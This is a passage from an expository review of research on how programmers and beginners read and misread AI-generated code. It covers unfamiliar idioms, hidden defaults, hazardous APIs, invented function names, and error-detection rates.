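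Tracing exposes the error if the reader picks suitable words. Both versions turn `["mum", "dad"]` into `["dad", "mum"]`, because those words are the same backwards. The reader also has to follow the code instead of the request, which can be difficult. When Zi and colleagues asked beginners what such functions would return, most of them gave, at least once, the output that the request called for instead of the one the code would produce.

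### How experienced programmers scan generated code

Few people trace every function an assistant gives them. In *Vibe coding*, Sarkar and Drosos (2025) studied what skilled programmers do instead. The term "vibe coding" comes from a February 2025 post by the computer scientist Andrej Karpathy, who described accepting all of a model's changes without reading them. Sarkar and Drosos analysed five videos, totalling almost eight and a half hours, in which four programmers talked through their work as they built or extended software. One was adding features to a gaming website, and another was making a tool to help international students apply for jobs.

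These programmers did look at the code, despite the term, but they jumped from place to place instead of reading line by line. Their editors showed each set of changes as a diff, with added lines in green and deleted lines in red. If the amount of green and red looked about right, they might accept the changes with little further reading. One accepted a large batch within two seconds. Otherwise they looked at the comments and at which functions the code used, and read more closely when something caught their eye.

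For some checks, the programmers opened other files to see whether the assistant had used the right address for a request to another part of the program, or the right names for a function's settings. One programmer noticed that the assistant was building a diagram out of basic web-page elements, and suspected that a library for the job already existed. A reader has to know what else is available to spot this, because the code itself may have nothing wrong with it.

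As the program grew, they also read to learn its main names and overall structure, which made later changes easier to judge at a glance. Someone who knows where the payment code is will notice if the assistant edits it after a request for a smaller font. One programmer could also tell that a change would probably require an edit to a second file, although the tool hadn't suggested one.

But accepting code that is roughly right can cause trouble later. In another video that Sarkar and Drosos describe, a user asked for past exchange rates and got a feature that looked up one date at a time. The user had wanted a range of dates but accepted it as good enough. When they later asked for a range in a different part of the program, the new code still fetched a single date, and the user blamed this on the earlier choice.

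Scanning saves a lot of time when an assistant changes hundreds of lines and most of them are routine. It is a good way to find code in the wrong place, a call to the wrong function or a huge change made for a small request. The programmers in the videos also ran their programs often, so they didn't have to catch everything by scanning.

It is much worse at finding a wrong value or an unwanted step. The faulty `reverseWords` has all the expected pieces, and its extra line is identical to one the reader has just accepted. In an experiment that Kuang and colleagues cite, programmers tended to skim code that repeated a pattern, so a mistake in a copy is easy to miss. The student's smoothing window would look the same in a diff whether it was the right length or twice as long. Scanning the `merge` line for familiar names would reveal nothing unusual either.

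A reader also has to look at an odd line to be surprised by it, and in a two-second scan they don't look at most lines. *Fixation-related potentials reveal that confusing program code elicits a late frontal positivity* (2024) describes an experiment that recorded people's brain activity as they read code. About half a second after they first looked at a confusing element, their brains showed a response similar to the one for an unexpected but plausible word. The researchers link this response to readers updating their understanding of what is going on.

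Sarkar and Drosos judge that the programmers mostly avoided trusting the assistant too much. That may be right, but mistakes that the programmers missed are harder to spot in a video than those they caught. The programmers were also performing for an audience, and one skipped a test to "just wing it". They could scan quickly because they already knew what the code should look like. A newcomer to the language can scroll through a diff at the same speed but may not recognise a wrong function name.

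## How unfamiliar functions and idioms mislead a reader

Unfamiliar code is more dangerous when the reader doesn't realise it is unfamiliar. Someone who wrongly thinks they recognise `[::-1]` has no reason to look it up. Something that isn't in the text, such as a function's default setting, is even harder to notice. Readers also can't tell from reading alone whether a function with a sensible name exists.

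### Constructs the reader has never seen

Zi and colleagues asked their 32 beginners what had made generated code hard to understand. Eighteen mentioned Python features they didn't know, such as slices and list comprehensions, 13 mentioned library functions, and seven had trouble with more basic programming concepts. One student was stuck on `word[::-1]` because they had "never seen two colons used like that before".

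This student knows which part of the code they don't understand, and can easily find out what it does by typing `"cat"[::-1]` into Python, which gives "tac". The two colons separate the slice's start, stop and step, and here only the step is filled in. Looking up the notation may be harder than looking up a library function by name, because punctuation is difficult to search for unless you know that Python programmers call this a slice.

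Some readers notice unfamiliar code and wrongly conclude that it is broken. Another student saw a function that called itself, thought this was probably a mistake, and predicted an error for every input. In fact, this is a standard technique called recursion, which is useful for jobs such as searching folders inside folders. A reader like this may throw away working code, which wastes time but is safer than accepting a wrong line.

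Someone with a deadline can skip unfamiliar parts of the code more easily than the students could, because the students had to predict what the code would return.

### Code that looks like something familiar

False carryover means mistakenly assuming that a construct behaves like a similar one the reader already knows. In *Knowledge Transfer and False Friends*, Du, Schantong and Siegmund compare it to the "false friends" that mislead language learners, such as the German word *Gift*, which means poison.

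Python slices offer plenty of opportunities. If `scores` is `[50, 90, 70]`, three slices that look much alike give three different results:

| Code | What it does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| `scores[:]` | Copies the list | `[50, 90, 70]` |
| `scores[:-1]` | Leaves out the last item | `[50, 90]` |
| `scores[::-1]` | Reverses the list | `[70, 90, 50]` |

Suppose a scientist wants to keep a copy of the original readings before smoothing them, and the assistant writes `original = readings[::-1]`. A reader who knows that `[:]` copies a list may assume `[::-1]` does the same and approve the line, but it also reverses the list, so the saved readings run backwards in time. The same misunderstanding can make a reader reject good code. `sorted(scores)[::-1][:3]` gives the three highest scores, but a reader who thinks `[::-1]` only makes a copy will expect the three lowest.

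Most research on this kind of mistake looks at people moving from one programming language to another. According to Runde, Cutts and Skaarseth, studies had mainly concerned experts before Ethel Tshukudu and Quintin Cutts proposed a model of how near-beginners make this move. The model sorts constructs by whether they look alike and whether they work alike in the two languages. A `while` loop looks and works much the same in Python and Java. Division looks the same but can work differently, since `7 / 2` is 3.5 in Python 3 and 3 in Java. A Python dictionary and a simple Java object look different, although both can store named values. The model predicts that learners will go by appearance, so they will read the loop correctly, misread the division and fail to see that they already understand the object.

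Tshukudu (2022), in *Understanding Conceptual Transfer in Students Learning a New Programming Language*, tested these predictions in four studies. In one, 70 students who had learned Python the year before and had spent three weeks on Java predicted the output of short programs in both languages. On constructs that look and work the same in both languages, they averaged 3.37 out of 4 in Java. On constructs that look the same but work differently, they averaged 1.27 in Java, compared with 3.40 on the matching Python questions.

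The biggest gap came from `==`, which tests whether two things are equal. With Python lists, it compares the contents. With Java arrays, it checks whether both names refer to the same array in memory, so it gives "false" for two separate arrays holding the same numbers. The students got this right 94% of the time in Python and 11% in Java, and 77% gave the Python answer to the Java question. Guessing between "true" and "false" would be right about half the time, so a score of 11% suggests that the students were confidently applying the wrong rule, and weren't just unsure about Java.

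Tshukudu also tested 33 postgraduates who were moving from Java to Python. After six weeks of Python, 91% answered a question about `for` loops correctly in Java, but only 15% did in Python. A Python loop takes items from a collection one at a time, while the Java version counts through their positions, so code inside the Java loop can skip an item by adding 1 to the counter. This doesn't work in Python, because the loop gives the variable its next value regardless.

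But the model did not predict that these postgraduates would do better at array equality in Python (67%) than in Java (33%), which was their first language. Tshukudu suggests that their knowledge of Java may have been fragile, as they had studied it for only a few months. That makes sense, because readers can't carry over a rule they never properly learned.

Professionals make these mistakes too. Shrestha, Botta and colleagues (2020), in *Here We Go Again*, examined 450 questions from the programming forum Stack Overflow in which people related one language to another. In 276 of them (61%), the person had assumed something about the new language that wasn't true. This isn't an error rate for programmers in general, as the researchers point out, and people who guess correctly seldom need to ask. In one question, an R user was trying to set a column of a table to 1 wherever another column exceeded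 some value. The working R code and one attempt in Python looked like this:

```
data[data$x > value, y] <- 1          # R
data['y'][data['x'] > value] = 1      # Python, with pandas
```

The Python line looks like a reasonable translation to an R user, but pandas changes a temporary copy and leaves the table as it was. Older versions sometimes changed the table, depending on details a reader could hardly be expected to know, but since version 3.0 this kind of line never does. Although pandas normally prints a warning, the program carries on with the old values.

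Some mistaken assumptions carried over from another language are harmless. Shrestha, Barik and Parnin (2018), in *It's Like Python But*, watched 20 graduate students who knew Python as they worked through lines of R. One thought that `read.csv` meant a function `csv` belonging to an object named `read`, as it would in Python. In R, the dot is part of the function's name. Despite this mistake, the student could still have worked out that the line reads a CSV file.

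These students used a tutorial that explained each piece of R by comparing it with Python. None of the 20 could pick out the correct way to select the first row of a table before the tutorial, and all of them could afterwards. The test came straight after the lesson and repeated the same questions, so it is weak evidence of how long the knowledge lasts. But after three weeks without lessons that deliberately compared the languages, most of Tshukudu's undergraduates were still misreading `==`. Readers may therefore struggle to discover false carryover alone, even if they can easily correct it once somebody points out the difference.

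The same operator can also do different things within a single language. In Python, `[1, 2] * 2` repeats the list and gives `[1, 2, 1, 2]`. If `x` is a NumPy array containing 1 and 2, `x * 2` doubles each number and gives 2 and 4. A reader who sees only `x * 2` has to find out what `x` is to know what the code does.

### Known functions with unfamiliar defaults

A default is the setting a function uses when the programmer doesn't choose one. It usually doesn't appear in the code, so a reader who knows the function's name and purpose may not realise the setting exists.

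The line `scores.std()` calculates the standard deviation, a measure of how spread out numbers are. For the scores 2, 4, 4, 4, 5, 5, 7 and 9, the mean is 5 and the squared distances from it add up to 32. If `scores` is a NumPy array, the function divides 32 by the number of scores, 8, and takes the square root, which gives 2.0. If `scores` is a pandas column, the function divides by 7, one less than the number of scores, and the answer is about 2.14.

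Dividing by *n* is right when the numbers are the whole group of interest, but *n* − 1 is the usual choice when they are a sample from a larger population, because a sample tends to understate the population's spread. R's `sd` function divides by *n* − 1, so an R user has good reason to expect the same from NumPy.

The pandas answer is always larger by a factor of √(*n*/(*n* − 1)). With a thousand values the difference is 0.05%, which rarely matters. With eight it is about 7%, and in an experiment with four mice per group it is 15%. A reader has to notice that the line depends on a choice of divisor, find where the program created `scores`, and decide which version the analysis needs. If the code said `scores.std(ddof=1)`, which tells either library to divide by *n* − 1, the reader would at least see an unfamiliar setting to look up.

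Python's `zip` function pairs up items from two lists, and by default it stops when the shorter one runs out. Suppose a class has three pupils, Ana, Ben and Cara, but Ben missed the test, so there are only two scores, 90 and 70:

```
names = ["Ana", "Ben", "Cara"]
scores = [90, 70]
results = dict(zip(names, scores))
```

The result is `{"Ana": 90, "Ben": 70}`. Cara is missing, and Ben has her score. Python prints no warning. In Python 3.10 and later, `zip(names, scores, strict=True)` stops the program with an error when the lengths differ, but this is not the default.

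A default also caused the `merge` line to drop patients with no visits. Another pandas function, `join`, combines tables too, but by default it keeps every row of the first one. A reader who knows one of these functions well could therefore be more likely to misjudge the other.

This problem can affect people who have no trouble reading a slice. Someone with only surface knowledge of a library, like many of the scientists in O'Brien's interviews, knows what `merge` and `std` are for, so a generated line that uses them looks familiar.

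### Hidden hazards and experience

Experienced programmers have had more time to run into unpleasant surprises. *API Blindspots* (Oliveira, Lin and colleagues, 2018) tested whether experience protects developers from functions with known security hazards. Each of the 109 developers in the study, 70 of them professionals, received six short Java programs, four of which contained a hazardous function. They were not told that the study was about security.

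In one program, the function `setDate` takes a date as text, puts the word "DATE" in front and runs the result as a Windows command. The input "10-12-2015" changes the date on the server, but "10-12-2015 && shutdown /s" changes the date and then turns the server off, because `&&` makes Windows run a second command. Developers had to choose the correct statement from a list of five, and the right answer was that the function "might do more than change the date".

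In 2023, Brun, Lin and colleagues, in *Blindspots in Python and Java APIs Result in Vulnerable Code*, repeated the experiment with 129 Python developers and new programs, and compared the results:

| Language | Correct answers, harmless function | Correct answers, hazardous function |
|---|---|---|
| Java | 46% | 29% |
| Python | 74% | 36% |

Years of programming and self-rated skill did not predict how well developers performed on the hazardous programs in either language. Developers rated the hazardous functions about as familiar as the harmless ones, and were about as confident in their answers on the hazardous programs as on the harmless ones.

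The drop in accuracy is a little hard to interpret because developers were asked about security for the hazardous programs but about what the code did for the harmless ones. Security questions may be harder in themselves. This doesn't affect the result about experience, which comes from comparing developers with one another on the hazardous programs.

Knowing about a particular hazard may still help, plausibly more than years in the job. The studies measured general experience, and somebody can write Java for twenty years without learning what can go wrong with the function that runs Windows commands. In the Python study, people who did better on a test of long-term memory also spotted more hazards. Brun and colleagues speculate that these people were better at remembering past encounters with the functions. Long-term memory was the only one of several mental abilities to show an effect,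 so the result could be due to chance.

One of the Python programs was written in Python 2.7 and used `input`, which in that version runs whatever the user types as Python code. In Python 3, the function with the same name just returns the text, so someone who learned the newer version could assume it did the same here and see nothing wrong. The main clue to the version was that the `print` statements had no brackets.

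The hazards reduced accuracy most in the simplest Python programs and the most complex Java programs. Brun and colleagues suggest that Python developers may take less care when a program looks easy. However, only three of the 22 Python programs were highly complex, so the difference between the languages needs more testing.

### Functions and packages that do not exist

Language models sometimes generate a call to a function that nobody has written. Suppose a doctor has one patient's blood samples in one table and clinic visits in another, and wants to match each sample with the visit closest to it in time. An assistant might suggest either of these lines:

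```
pd.merge_asof(samples, visits, on="date")
pd.merge_nearest(samples, visits, on="date")
```

The second has the clearer name, but only `merge_asof` exists in pandas. Someone who doesn't know pandas well could easily trust the wrong one, because invented names follow the same conventions as real ones and often describe the job better. The first line is also wrong, because `merge_asof` by default matches each sample with the latest visit on or before the sample's date, even if there was another visit the day after. To get the closest visit, the doctor needs to add `direction="nearest"`.

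Early versions of ChatGPT invented names fairly often in specialised areas. *An Investigation into Misuse of Java Security APIs by Large Language Models* (2024) reports on 48 programming tasks involving five sets of security functions. With Java's long-established cryptography functions, 91% of ChatGPT's programs were valid. With Google's Play Integrity functions, which help an app check that it is running on a genuine device, only 26% were. The invalid programs had several causes, including scarce training data and difficult tasks, so these figures don't measure how often ChatGPT invented names. But some programs imported things that don't exist, such as a component called `AndroidCheck` under a plausible Google address. In another program, ChatGPT added "draft10" to the name of a real package.

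Models have improved enormously since then, so the percentages are out of date, but the pattern may persist. If models invent names mostly in libraries that appear rarely in their training data, few readers will know those libraries well enough to spot the invented names.

A reader can find out whether an unfamiliar function exists by searching for its name in the library's documentation. Invented packages need more caution. Packages are bundles of code that other people have published, and Python programmers usually install them from a public index where anyone can claim an unused name. If someone notices a name that models tend to invent and uploads harmful code under it, a reader who searches for the package will find it and be able to install it. The reader therefore has to check who published the package as well as whether it exists.

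### What running the code reveals

Running the line with `merge_nearest` immediately produces an error that names the missing function. An invented function can therefore be the easiest mistake to find by running the code, even when it is almost impossible to recognise by reading. A coding agent that runs its own code will often find and replace such a function before a person sees it.

A call to an invented function doesn't always cause an error right away. Python looks up a function only when it reaches the line that calls it, so if that line is in the part of the program that handles empty files, the error appears only when somebody supplies an empty file. Java is stricter because its compiler checks that functions exist before the program can start. Even when the call runs, the generated code may catch any error and continue, which can hide the error message.

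Invented settings can be even harder to notice. In JavaScript, `fetch` requests data from a web address, and a programmer can pass it options. A model might write `fetch(url, { timeout: 5000 })`, which looks as if it cancels the request after five seconds. But the standard `fetch` has no `timeout` option and ignores options it doesn't recognise. The line works normally until a server fails to respond, and then the program may wait much longer than five seconds.

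| What the reader doesn't know | Example | What an ordinary run shows |
|---|---|---|
| What a construct does | `word[::-1]` | The reversed word, if the program displays it |
| That a similar construct works differently | `==` on two Java arrays | "False" where the reader expected "true", if they check |
| What the default is | `zip(names, scores)` | A normal-looking result |
| That a function is hazardous | `setDate` | The correct date |
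| That a function doesn't exist | `pd.merge_nearest(...)` | An error, once Python reaches the line |
| That a setting doesn't exist | `timeout` in `fetch` | Nothing unusual, unless the server is slow |

For slices and false carryovers, running the code helps most if the reader first writes down the output they expect. Otherwise they may see `[70, 90, 50]` and accept it as the scores without remembering the original order.

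Defaults and hazards are the most troublesome because a reader can miss them even after reading the code carefully and running it successfully. Oliveira and colleagues chose hazardous programs that did their normal job correctly, so trying `setDate` with a normal date would have shown no problem. Participants in the Python study could use outside resources, but none reported running the code, and running it might not have helped them much.

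Running the code can expose these problems if the input is two lists of different lengths for `zip`, a patient with no visits for `merge`, or a date with a second command attached for `setDate`. But a reader usually has to suspect the problem before thinking to try that input.

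## How much idioms slow or mislead readers in experiments

Researchers usually test whether compact code is harder to read by writing compact and plain versions of the same program and comparing how well people handle each. The compact version often takes longer to read or causes more mistakes, but the difference depends on the construct and the reader. Most of these experiments used human-written code. Zi and colleagues used generated code, but compared it with an English description instead of a plainer program.

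### Beginners reading generated code

Zi and colleagues recruited 32 students who had finished one introductory Python course and no other programming courses. Each student did five tasks, for a total of 160. In each task, the student first read a description of a function, with one example input and output, and predicted what the function should return for three more inputs. The student then saw a function that Code Llama had generated for the same problem and predicted what it would return for the same three inputs. The researchers warned the students that the code might contain bugs.

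Students got all three predictions right for 95 of the descriptions (59%) but only 52 of the functions (32.5%). By the less strict measure of counting each prediction separately, they were right about 81% of the time for the descriptions and 45% for the functions.

In most of these failures, the student had understood the task. In 55 tasks, students got the description right and then failed on the code. Even when they knew what the function was supposed to do, they read the code correctly only 42% of the time.

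Students did significantly worse on the half of the functions that were faulty, though faulty code may not be harder to read. If a function works as described, a student can be right without reading the code by repeating their answers from the description, but this fails when the function is faulty. Students do seem to have repeated their answers, since 29 of the 32 did so at least once when the code returned something else. The 32.5% may therefore overstate how much of the code they could read.

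Only three students said they had assumed the code would work as described. Zi and colleagues suspect automation bias, but a student who can't follow a function may also rely on the description because they have nothing better.

On the other hand, predicting the exact output is harder than noticing that something is wrong. Sixteen students said they had come across a function that looked wrong but couldn't work out what it would return. Ten of them could point to where it departed from the description, which would be enough to reject the code outside an experiment.

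It is hard to tell how much of the difficulty came from idioms. More than half of the students blamed unfamiliar Python features, and the researchers found that the unfamiliar code was typically short, idiomatic Python that first courses seldom teach. But they didn't compare idiomatic code with plain code. They found no significant difference between "complex" and "non-complex" functions, where complex functions were those containing a loop, a comprehension or recursion. This definition treats an ordinary loop the same as a comprehension. They also applied it inconsistently, labeling the correct version of `reverseWords` non-complex even though it has a loop. Both versions of that function contain `[::-1]`, so comparing them can't show how much that idiom matters.

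Code Llama was one of the strongest publicly available models for writing code when the researchers prepared the tasks in June 2024, but it is now far behind. A newer model would make fewer mistakes, but that alone would hardly change the results, because the researchers chose the functions so that half were faulty. A change in style could matter more, since these students would have had less trouble reading plain loops.

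### Loops and comprehensions

Here are two ways to count the even numbers in a list. `n % 2` is the remainder after dividing `n` by 2, which is 0 for even numbers.

```
count = 0
for n in numbers:
    if n % 2 == 0:
        count = count + 1
```

```
count = len([n for n in numbers if n % 2 == 0])
```

The second version uses a list comprehension to collect the even numbers and then counts them. *Comprehending Python Repetition Structures* (da Costa and da Costa, 2026) tracked the eye movements of 32 Brazilian undergraduates as they worked out what programs like these, four to eight lines long, would print. Each student saw three programs with a `for` loop and three that used something else, and nobody saw both versions of the same program.

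The median time students spent looking at a comprehension was 62.5% longer than for the matching loop. They also took 55% longer over the whole program when it had a comprehension. The second result is more reliable because only it remained statistically significant after a strict correction for multiple comparisons. Students also needed about a quarter more attempts to answer when the program had a comprehension, but this difference could be due to chance.

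Eye movements suggest how the students spent the extra time. Their eyes moved gradually through the lines of the loop version, but in the comprehension version they kept going back to the comprehension and the list of numbers. Da Costa and da Costa think the students were working through the expression piece by piece. That is plausible, but a comprehension also puts on one line what a loop spreads over several, so people would look at that line more often even if it were no harder to understand. This difference in layout doesn't bias the time measured for the whole program.

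Compactness may not be the main cause, either. Some of the programs used a `while` loop, which is longer than a `for` loop because the programmer has to set up a counter and increase it by hand. Students took about 60% longer over these programs, although the times varied so much that the difference wasn't statistically significant. They kept returning to the lines that controlled the counter. Students may have been fastest with the kind of loop they knew best. Some complained that comprehensions pack too much into one line, while others said comprehensions were easier to read once you understood the syntax.

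### Changing code instead of reading it

Zid, Zampetti and colleagues (2024), in *A Study on the Pythonic Functional Constructs' Understandability*, tested people with more experience. They paid 209 developers, most of whom had been programming for less than five years, to change six short programs. Three used compact constructs, and the other three were procedural, using ordinary loops and named functions. The researchers ran each changed program to see whether it gave the right output.

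One of the compact constructs was the lambda, a small function without a name. In `sorted(pupils, key=lambda p: p["score"])`, the lambda makes Python sort the pupils by score. The procedural alternative is to first define a function, such as `get_score`, and then refer to it by name. The researchers also tested comprehensions and the functions `map`, `filter` and `reduce`, which apply another function to the items of a list.

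| Construct | Correct changes to compact code | Correct changes to procedural code |
|---|---|---|
| Lambda | 53.3% | 54.8% |
| Comprehension | 47.1% | 54.3% |
| `map`, `filter` or `reduce` | 38.1% | 40.5% |

According to the paper's abstract, lambdas were easier to modify than procedural code, but comprehensions were not. However, these percentages show almost no difference for lambdas, and the seven-point gap for comprehensions is small enough to be due to chance.

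The claim in the abstract comes from a statistical model that also includes each program's complexity. The researchers scored complexity by starting at 1 and adding 1 for every condition, loop or `for` part of a comprehension. For example, `[[i + j for j in range(3)] for i in range(2)]` has a complexity of 3.

For lambdas, the model gives an odds ratio of 0.11, where the odds are the number of successes for every failure. This seems to mean that procedural code cut the odds of a correct change by 89%. However, the figure applies to a program with a complexity of 0, and the simplest program in the study had a complexity of 1. The model's coefficients give these odds ratios for the levels of complexity that the developers actually saw:

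| Complexity | Procedural code compared with lambdas | Procedural code compared with comprehensions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | Not tested |
| 2 | 0.79 | 2.6 |
| 3 | 2.1 | 1.7 |
| 4 | 5.6 | 1.1 |
| 5 | Not tested | 0.71 |
| 6 | Not tested | 0.46 |

A value above 1 means developers did better with the procedural code, and a value below 1 means they did better with the compact code. Simple lambdas were easier to change than named functions, but complicated lambdas were harder. Simple comprehensions were harder to change than loops, but complicated ones were easier. Zid and colleagues suggest that a comprehension keeps the complicated parts together, while the procedural version spreads them over many lines.

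That may be right, but there is little evidence at the extremes. Only one lambda program had a complexity of 4, and only one comprehension program had a complexity of 6. If either was unusually easy or hard for another reason, the difference would appear in the model as an effect of complexity.

The developers' opinions were much clearer than their results. When they saw two versions of a program side by side, 84% found the procedural version easier to understand than the lambda, and only 6% preferred the lambda. For comprehensions, 61% found the procedural version easier and 26% preferred the comprehension. But these opinions had almost no relationship with how well people did on the changes, so someone who finds comprehensions clear may still get them wrong.

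### Atoms of confusion

An atom of confusion is a tiny piece of code, much smaller than a comprehension, that people often misread even though there is a plainer way to write the same thing. Gopstein, Iannacone and colleagues introduced the idea in *Understanding misunderstandings in source code* (2017). They took 19 candidate patterns from code already known to be confusing, much of it from a contest to write the most obscure C program. They asked 73 people to predict the output of very short programs with and without these patterns. Fifteen of the patterns caused significantly more mistakes.

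These patterns also appear outside contests, about once every 23 lines in 14 popular C and C++ projects, according to *Prevalence of Confusing Code in Software Projects* (2018).

Langhout and Aniche (2021), in *Atoms of Confusion in Java*, repeated the experiment with 132 computer science students, most of them in their first year. They adapted 14 of the patterns to Java. Students gave wrong answers 37% of the time when a program contained one of the patterns, and 13% of the time when it didn't. These are four of the patterns:

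| Java code | What it does | Wrong answers | Wrong answers with plainer code |
|---|---|---|---|
| `a = b++;` | Copies `b` into `a`, then adds 1 to `b` | 17 of 31 | 3 of 35 |
| `a = 013;` | Sets `a` to 11, because the leading 0 means base 8 | 16 of 20 | 10 of 22 |
| `a = (int) 1.99f;` | Sets `a` to 1, because Java drops the decimals | 13 of 23 | 1 of 19 |
| `b = a == 3 ? 2 : 1;` | Sets `b` to 2 if `a` is 3, and otherwise to 1 | 6 of 29 | 0 of 27 |

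The differences were statistically significant for seven of the 14 patterns, including the first three in the table. The abstract says that students were 2.7 to 56 times more likely to make mistakes with these seven patterns, but those figures are odds ratios, which make the effect sound bigger than it is. For the pattern with an odds ratio of 2.7, students got half of the answers wrong, which is less than twice the 27% they got wrong with the plainer code. The 56 comes from code with no indentation to show which lines belonged to a loop. Students got 17 of 33 answers wrong with this pattern and none of 26 without it. With so few answers, the true odds ratio could be from about 3 to 1,000.

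The number `013` misled most of the students who had to say what it did, even though it doesn't look unfamiliar. When other students saw it next to a plainer version, only five of 18 thought `013` was more confusing, and eight thought the plainer version was. Many students did know that `b++` was a problem, and one said they could never remember whether it gave the old value or the new one.

Not all atoms of confusion are idioms. Leaving out indentation is just careless, and few people would write `013` when they meant 11. The closest to a Python idiom is probably the conditional operator, `? :`, a common way to shorten a choice between two values. The studies also deliberately left out code that depends on knowing a library, so they can't show how often people misread functions like `merge`.

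In *Thinking Aloud about Confusing Code*, Gopstein, Fayard and colleagues (2020) listened to five master's students and nine professional programmers work through eight short C programs each, to find out why people misread these patterns. The programmers made 17 mistakes, and unfamiliar code played a part in nine of them. In two others, the programmer assumed that C worked like another language. One student, for example, guessed that the 0 in `013` had no effect because he thought Python ignored it. In the rest, programmers misremembered a construct they had seen before or lost concentration.

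These interviews also revealed problems with output prediction as a test. Seven of the 17 mistakes were caused partly or entirely by something other than the pattern the program was meant to test. People also sometimes got the right answer for the wrong reason. One professional wrongly believed that "and" and "or" had equal priority in C and that the computer worked from left to right, but this gave the correct output for the program in front of him. Experiments that only count correct answers would not detect this misunderstanding.

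### Are models confused by the same code?

*How do Humans and LLMs Process Confusing Code?* (Abdelsalam, Peitek and colleagues, 2025) compared human reactions to atoms of confusion with those of a code-writing language model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B. The human data came from the earlier experiment that recorded the brain activity of 24 people as they read code.

A language model processes text as a series of tokens, which are words or parts of words, and calculates how likely each possible next token is. Its perplexity for a token is 1 divided by the probability it calculated for that token, so high perplexity means the model calculated a low probability. A probability of 50% gives a perplexity of 2, and a probability of 0.2% gives a perplexity of 500.

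The model's perplexity was higher for confusing code than for plainer code that did the same thing. Among the confusing snippets, those with higher perplexity tended to produce a stronger response in people's brains (a correlation of 0.47), but there was almost no relationship among the plainer ones (0.05).

The researchers then tried using perplexity to find confusing code automatically. It flagged 64% of the known patterns, but also 38% of the matching places in the plainer versions, so it would raise many false alarms.

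Perplexity and brain responses both measure surprise, and neither shows whether a reader would misread the code. They are also a poor guide to what a newcomer will struggle with. `[::-1]` stumped one of the students in the experiment by Zi and colleagues, but it probably has low perplexity because it is common in the public Python code that models learn from. A tool that relied on perplexity would therefore probably not flag it.

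Models generally write code that is statistically likely, so they may avoid some of the stranger atoms of confusion, such as `013`. The same tendency would lead them to use idioms that experienced programmers like.

### The case for idioms

Many programmers would object that idioms make code easier to read. Here is a longer way to remove repeated names from a list:

```
unique = []
for name in names:
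    if name not in unique:
        unique.append(name)
```

A beginner who understands loops can trace these four lines but may not know what `list(dict.fromkeys(names))` does. Someone who has used the idiom many times can recognise it at a glance, whereas in the long version they have to check that the `not` is there and that the last line is in the right place.

Many of the developers in the study by Zid and colleagues would agree. When asked why they used comprehensions, the developers mentioned readability 89 times and shorter code 76 times. Some of the Java students also preferred the conditional operator to the four or more lines it replaced, because it was quicker to read if you knew both forms.

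If so, how hard code is depends on who is reading it. The interviews by Gopstein and colleagues support this. The students made 14 mistakes in 40 attempts, while the professionals made 3 in 72. The difference is large, but it comes from only 14 people, and the professionals had far more general experience as well as more knowledge of these patterns.

The results from Zid and colleagues are less clear. Developers who used lambdas more often found them easier to understand, relative to procedural code. But they weren't measurably better at changing them correctly, and the same was true for comprehensions. This may be because the question about use was crude, with only four possible answers, or because most of the developers were fairly junior. The evidence that familiarity makes idioms feel easier is stronger than the evidence that it prevents mistakes, although it probably does both.

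Most participants in these experiments were students or had only a few years' experience. One group of undergraduates spent 62.5% longer on comprehensions than on loops, but experienced Python programmers might well have been faster with the comprehension than with the loop.

### How much compact code models write

These results matter little for generated code if models rarely use idioms. Measurements of generated code mostly deal with other things, but they give some indication of how often idioms appear.

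Xu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *code_transformed*, had 11 models solve 200 problems from Codeforces, a programming contest website. Each model solved each problem 32 times. The researchers compared the programs with ones people submitted before 2020, when hardly anyone used a language model to write code. They measured complexity much as Zid and colleagues did, by counting conditions and loops.

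In Python, all 11 models wrote more complex programs than the human ones. In C and C++, every model except Gemma 3 27B wrote less complex programs than the human ones. Xu and colleagues suggest that models may be more used to solving this kind of problem in C and C++.

This doesn't mean that generated Python is full of idioms, and it could even mean that it has few. A loop that reverses a list adds 1 to a program's complexity score, while `[::-1]` adds nothing. If a model replaced such loops with idioms, its code would be shorter and score as less complex, even though a beginner would find it harder to read.

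The models do better on other measures in the same study. For example, they can produce code with lower Halstead difficulty than people do. Halstead difficulty rises when a program uses many different operators and often reuses the same variables and values. Contest programs are also an odd standard for comparison, because people write them in a hurry and nobody has to maintain them.

Models also tend to use longer names than people do, such as `max_length` where a person might write `ml`, and to join words with underscores. This style has become more common in the code that researchers publish with their papers. The share of function names in their Python code that used underscores rose from 40.7% in early 2023 to 49.8% in the third quarter of 2025. Language models probably contributed to the change, but some of these trends began before people were using them. The complexity of the published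 code showed no clear trend.

Descriptive names should help a reader see what a program is for, but the reader may still not know exactly what the code does, as with `reverseWords`.

An older comparison was less favourable to models. *Investigating The Smells of LLM-generated Code* (Paul, Zhu and Bayley, 2025) looked in Java programs for "code smells", which are signs that code will be hard to maintain, such as a function that is much too long. It found 63% more smells on average in programs by Gemini Pro, ChatGPT, Codex and Falcon than in solutions by textbook authors and professional programmers, and the gap was wider for more complex tasks. All four models are several generations old, so the study is mainly useful as a record of how early models wrote. The models that Xu and colleagues tested came out in 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may write differently.

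The most direct evidence about idioms still comes from the experiment by Zi and colleagues, in which Code Llama wrote idiomatic Python. That style would be unremarkable in a team of professionals, who can mostly read each other's idioms. But many people ask a model for code in a language they only half know, and the idioms that save professionals time are the ones these readers are least likely to have seen.

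## How many errors reading catches

Someone who misreads an idiom may still notice that the code is wrong. In the experiment by Zi and colleagues, some students couldn't say what a function would return but could point to where it departed from its description. To measure how many errors reading catches, researchers give people code with known errors and count how many they notice. They have done this with human-written code since the 1970s. Far fewer studies have used generated code, and those described below involve models that are now old.

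### From missed errors to accepted errors

The detection rate, *h*, is the share of faulty pieces of code that a reader identifies as faulty. The false alarm rate, *f*, is the share of correct pieces that the reader rejects. To work out how much of the accepted code is faulty, you also need *p*, the share that was faulty before anyone read it.

Suppose a model writes 100 functions and 20 of them are faulty, so *p* is 0.2. (All the numbers in this example are illustrative.) A reader with a detection rate of 0.6 rejects 12 of the faulty functions and accepts the other 8. If the false alarm rate is 0.1, the reader also rejects 8 of the 80 correct functions and accepts 72. That makes 80 accepted functions, of which 8, or 10%, are faulty. The general formula for the faulty share of accepted code is:

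`p(1 − h) / [p(1 − h) + (1 − p)(1 − f)]`

The top of the fraction is the faulty code that the reader accepts, and the bottom is all the code that the reader accepts.

If the functions use a library the reader doesn't know, *h* may fall. The reader may also reject more good code, like the student who mistook recursion for an error, which would raise *f*.

| Reader | *h* | *f* | Faulty share of accepted code |
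|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 0 | 0 | 20% |
| Knows the library | 0.6 | 0.1 | 10% |
| Doesn't know it and misses more errors | 0.3 | 0.1 | 16% |
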